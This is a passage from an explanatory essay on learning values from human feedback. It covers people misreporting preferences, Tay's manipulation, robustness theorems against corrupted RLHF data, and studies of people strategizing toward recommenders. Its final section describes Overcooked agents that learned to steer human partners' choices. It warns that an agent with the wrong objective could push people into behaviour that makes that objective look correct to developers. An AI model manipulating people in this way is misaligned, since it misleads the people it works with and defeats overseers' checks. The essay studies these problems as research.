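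But if she also eats the meal she makes, pasta gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and soup gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she has no reason to pretend. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that counting the demonstration's own reward reduces the share of possible preferences for which lying benefits her from a third to a ninth. Lying never benefits her if the demonstration matters enough relative to what the robot does later.

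This is an argument for learning from what people do for their own purposes, because misleading the system then has consequences for them. For example, a driver who takes a slow route to mislead a navigation app arrives late. This deterrent weakens if the system will act on what it learns many times, because the driver may accept one late arrival in exchange for years of better directions.

Rating two clips falsely takes a rater almost no effort. Misleading Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations, also took almost no effort. Users taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to how extreme the users' messages were and partly to how many they sent.

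### Errors, attacks and incentives

Random error, corruption and strategic misreporting need different defences. Suppose a navigation company collects 1,000 comparisons of routes, 60 of them about driving past a school. If people answer wrongly at random 10% of the time, about six of those 60 answers will be wrong, and collecting more answers will make the majority view clearer. An attacker who can alter 10% of the data can change 100 answers, which is enough to reverse all 60. Collecting ten times as many comparisons doesn't help if the attacker can still alter 10% of them.

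When people misreport strategically, all of their answers may be false, because every resident can exaggerate how unpleasant it is to drive down her own street. A different rule can make honesty the residents' best choice, but an attacker who only wants to do damage would still have no reason to be honest.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* deals with attacks on data about several agents. Each record contains two joint trajectories and one preference per agent. An attacker who can see the whole data set may change a share ε < 1/2 of the records in any way, including the trajectories. Apart from the corruption, the paper assumes linear Markov games and Bradley-Terry preferences, as does the earlier theorem about solo deviations.

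The guarantee depends on what the uncorrupted data cover. If they cover every direction in the feature space, the part of the Nash gap due to corruption is roughly proportional to ε, the fraction of records corrupted. If they cover only an equilibrium and the deviations from it by a single player, that part is roughly proportional to √ε. With 1% of the records corrupted, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1. In both cases, a larger data set reduces the error from limited data but not the error from corruption.

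The theorem for full coverage also requires a measure of coverage to be at least five times ε, so tolerating corruption of nearly half the data would take very thorough coverage. The theorem's bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps and exceeds 22,000 for ten steps, so the bound is of little use for long games unless the corruption is tiny.

The methods that search for a Nash equilibrium are also too slow to be practical. A faster version with the same √ε guarantee finds a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. In this equilibrium, agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. For example, Ana and Ben could toss one coin each morning to decide who takes the bridge. Their journeys would average 15 minutes, but either would average 20 by ignoring the coin. All these guarantees are theorems and do not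 show how the methods would perform on feedback from people.

### Evidence that people respond strategically

Studies have tested whether people change their behaviour when they know a system is learning from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed data from 657 of them. They told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

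All participants heard randomly chosen songs, so the algorithm's recommendations can't explain the difference. Participants also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end than when they thought the study was about the general population's taste. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they try to influence recommendations in daily life. Some ignore songs they like to avoid hearing too many similar ones.

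Many of these listeners are helping the algorithm serve them, and they aren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. But a learner that treats a skipped song as a disliked one will infer the wrong preferences, and it may also mispredict how they would behave with a different algorithm.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports a similar effect in five studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People changed their decisions to teach an AI system the behaviour they wanted from it. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and involved payments of $1 to $6.

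The two experiments support the assumption that people respond to how a system learns, but neither had people with conflicting goals compete to influence a shared system, as the housemates do. The experiments therefore don't show how often people would exaggerate at one another's expense, or whether a median or a vote would stop them.

### When the learner influences its partner

An AI agent can also change the behaviour that a value learner would use as evidence. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, then had ten people play with the agents. In one kitchen, soup was worth twice as much if the person delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate near its human partner, and in one game the partner put down her onion and served the soup.

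Nobody in the recordings had passed a plate this way. The agent combined two things people had sometimes done, putting a plate down on a counter and picking up a plate that was close by.

In another test, tomato soup was worth twice as much as other soups. An agent that also estimated its partner's current strategy learned to stand between her and the onions until she went for the tomatoes. When Hong and colleagues replaced the human partner with a program that always fetched onions, this agent did no better than the other agents, so its advantage with people came from changing what they did.

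If a value learner saw only the person's side of these games, it would conclude without justification that she prefers tomatoes to onions and likes serving soup. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could push people towards worse behaviour. If developers then checked the objective against that behaviour, the objective would appear correct.

A learner can avoid part of the problem by recording the agent's position and giving less weight to choices the partner made while the agent was in her way. That may not be enough, because the agents were designed to change a partner's strategy as well as her next move. If an agent has blocked her path to the onions several times, she may keep fetching tomatoes after it has moved aside.
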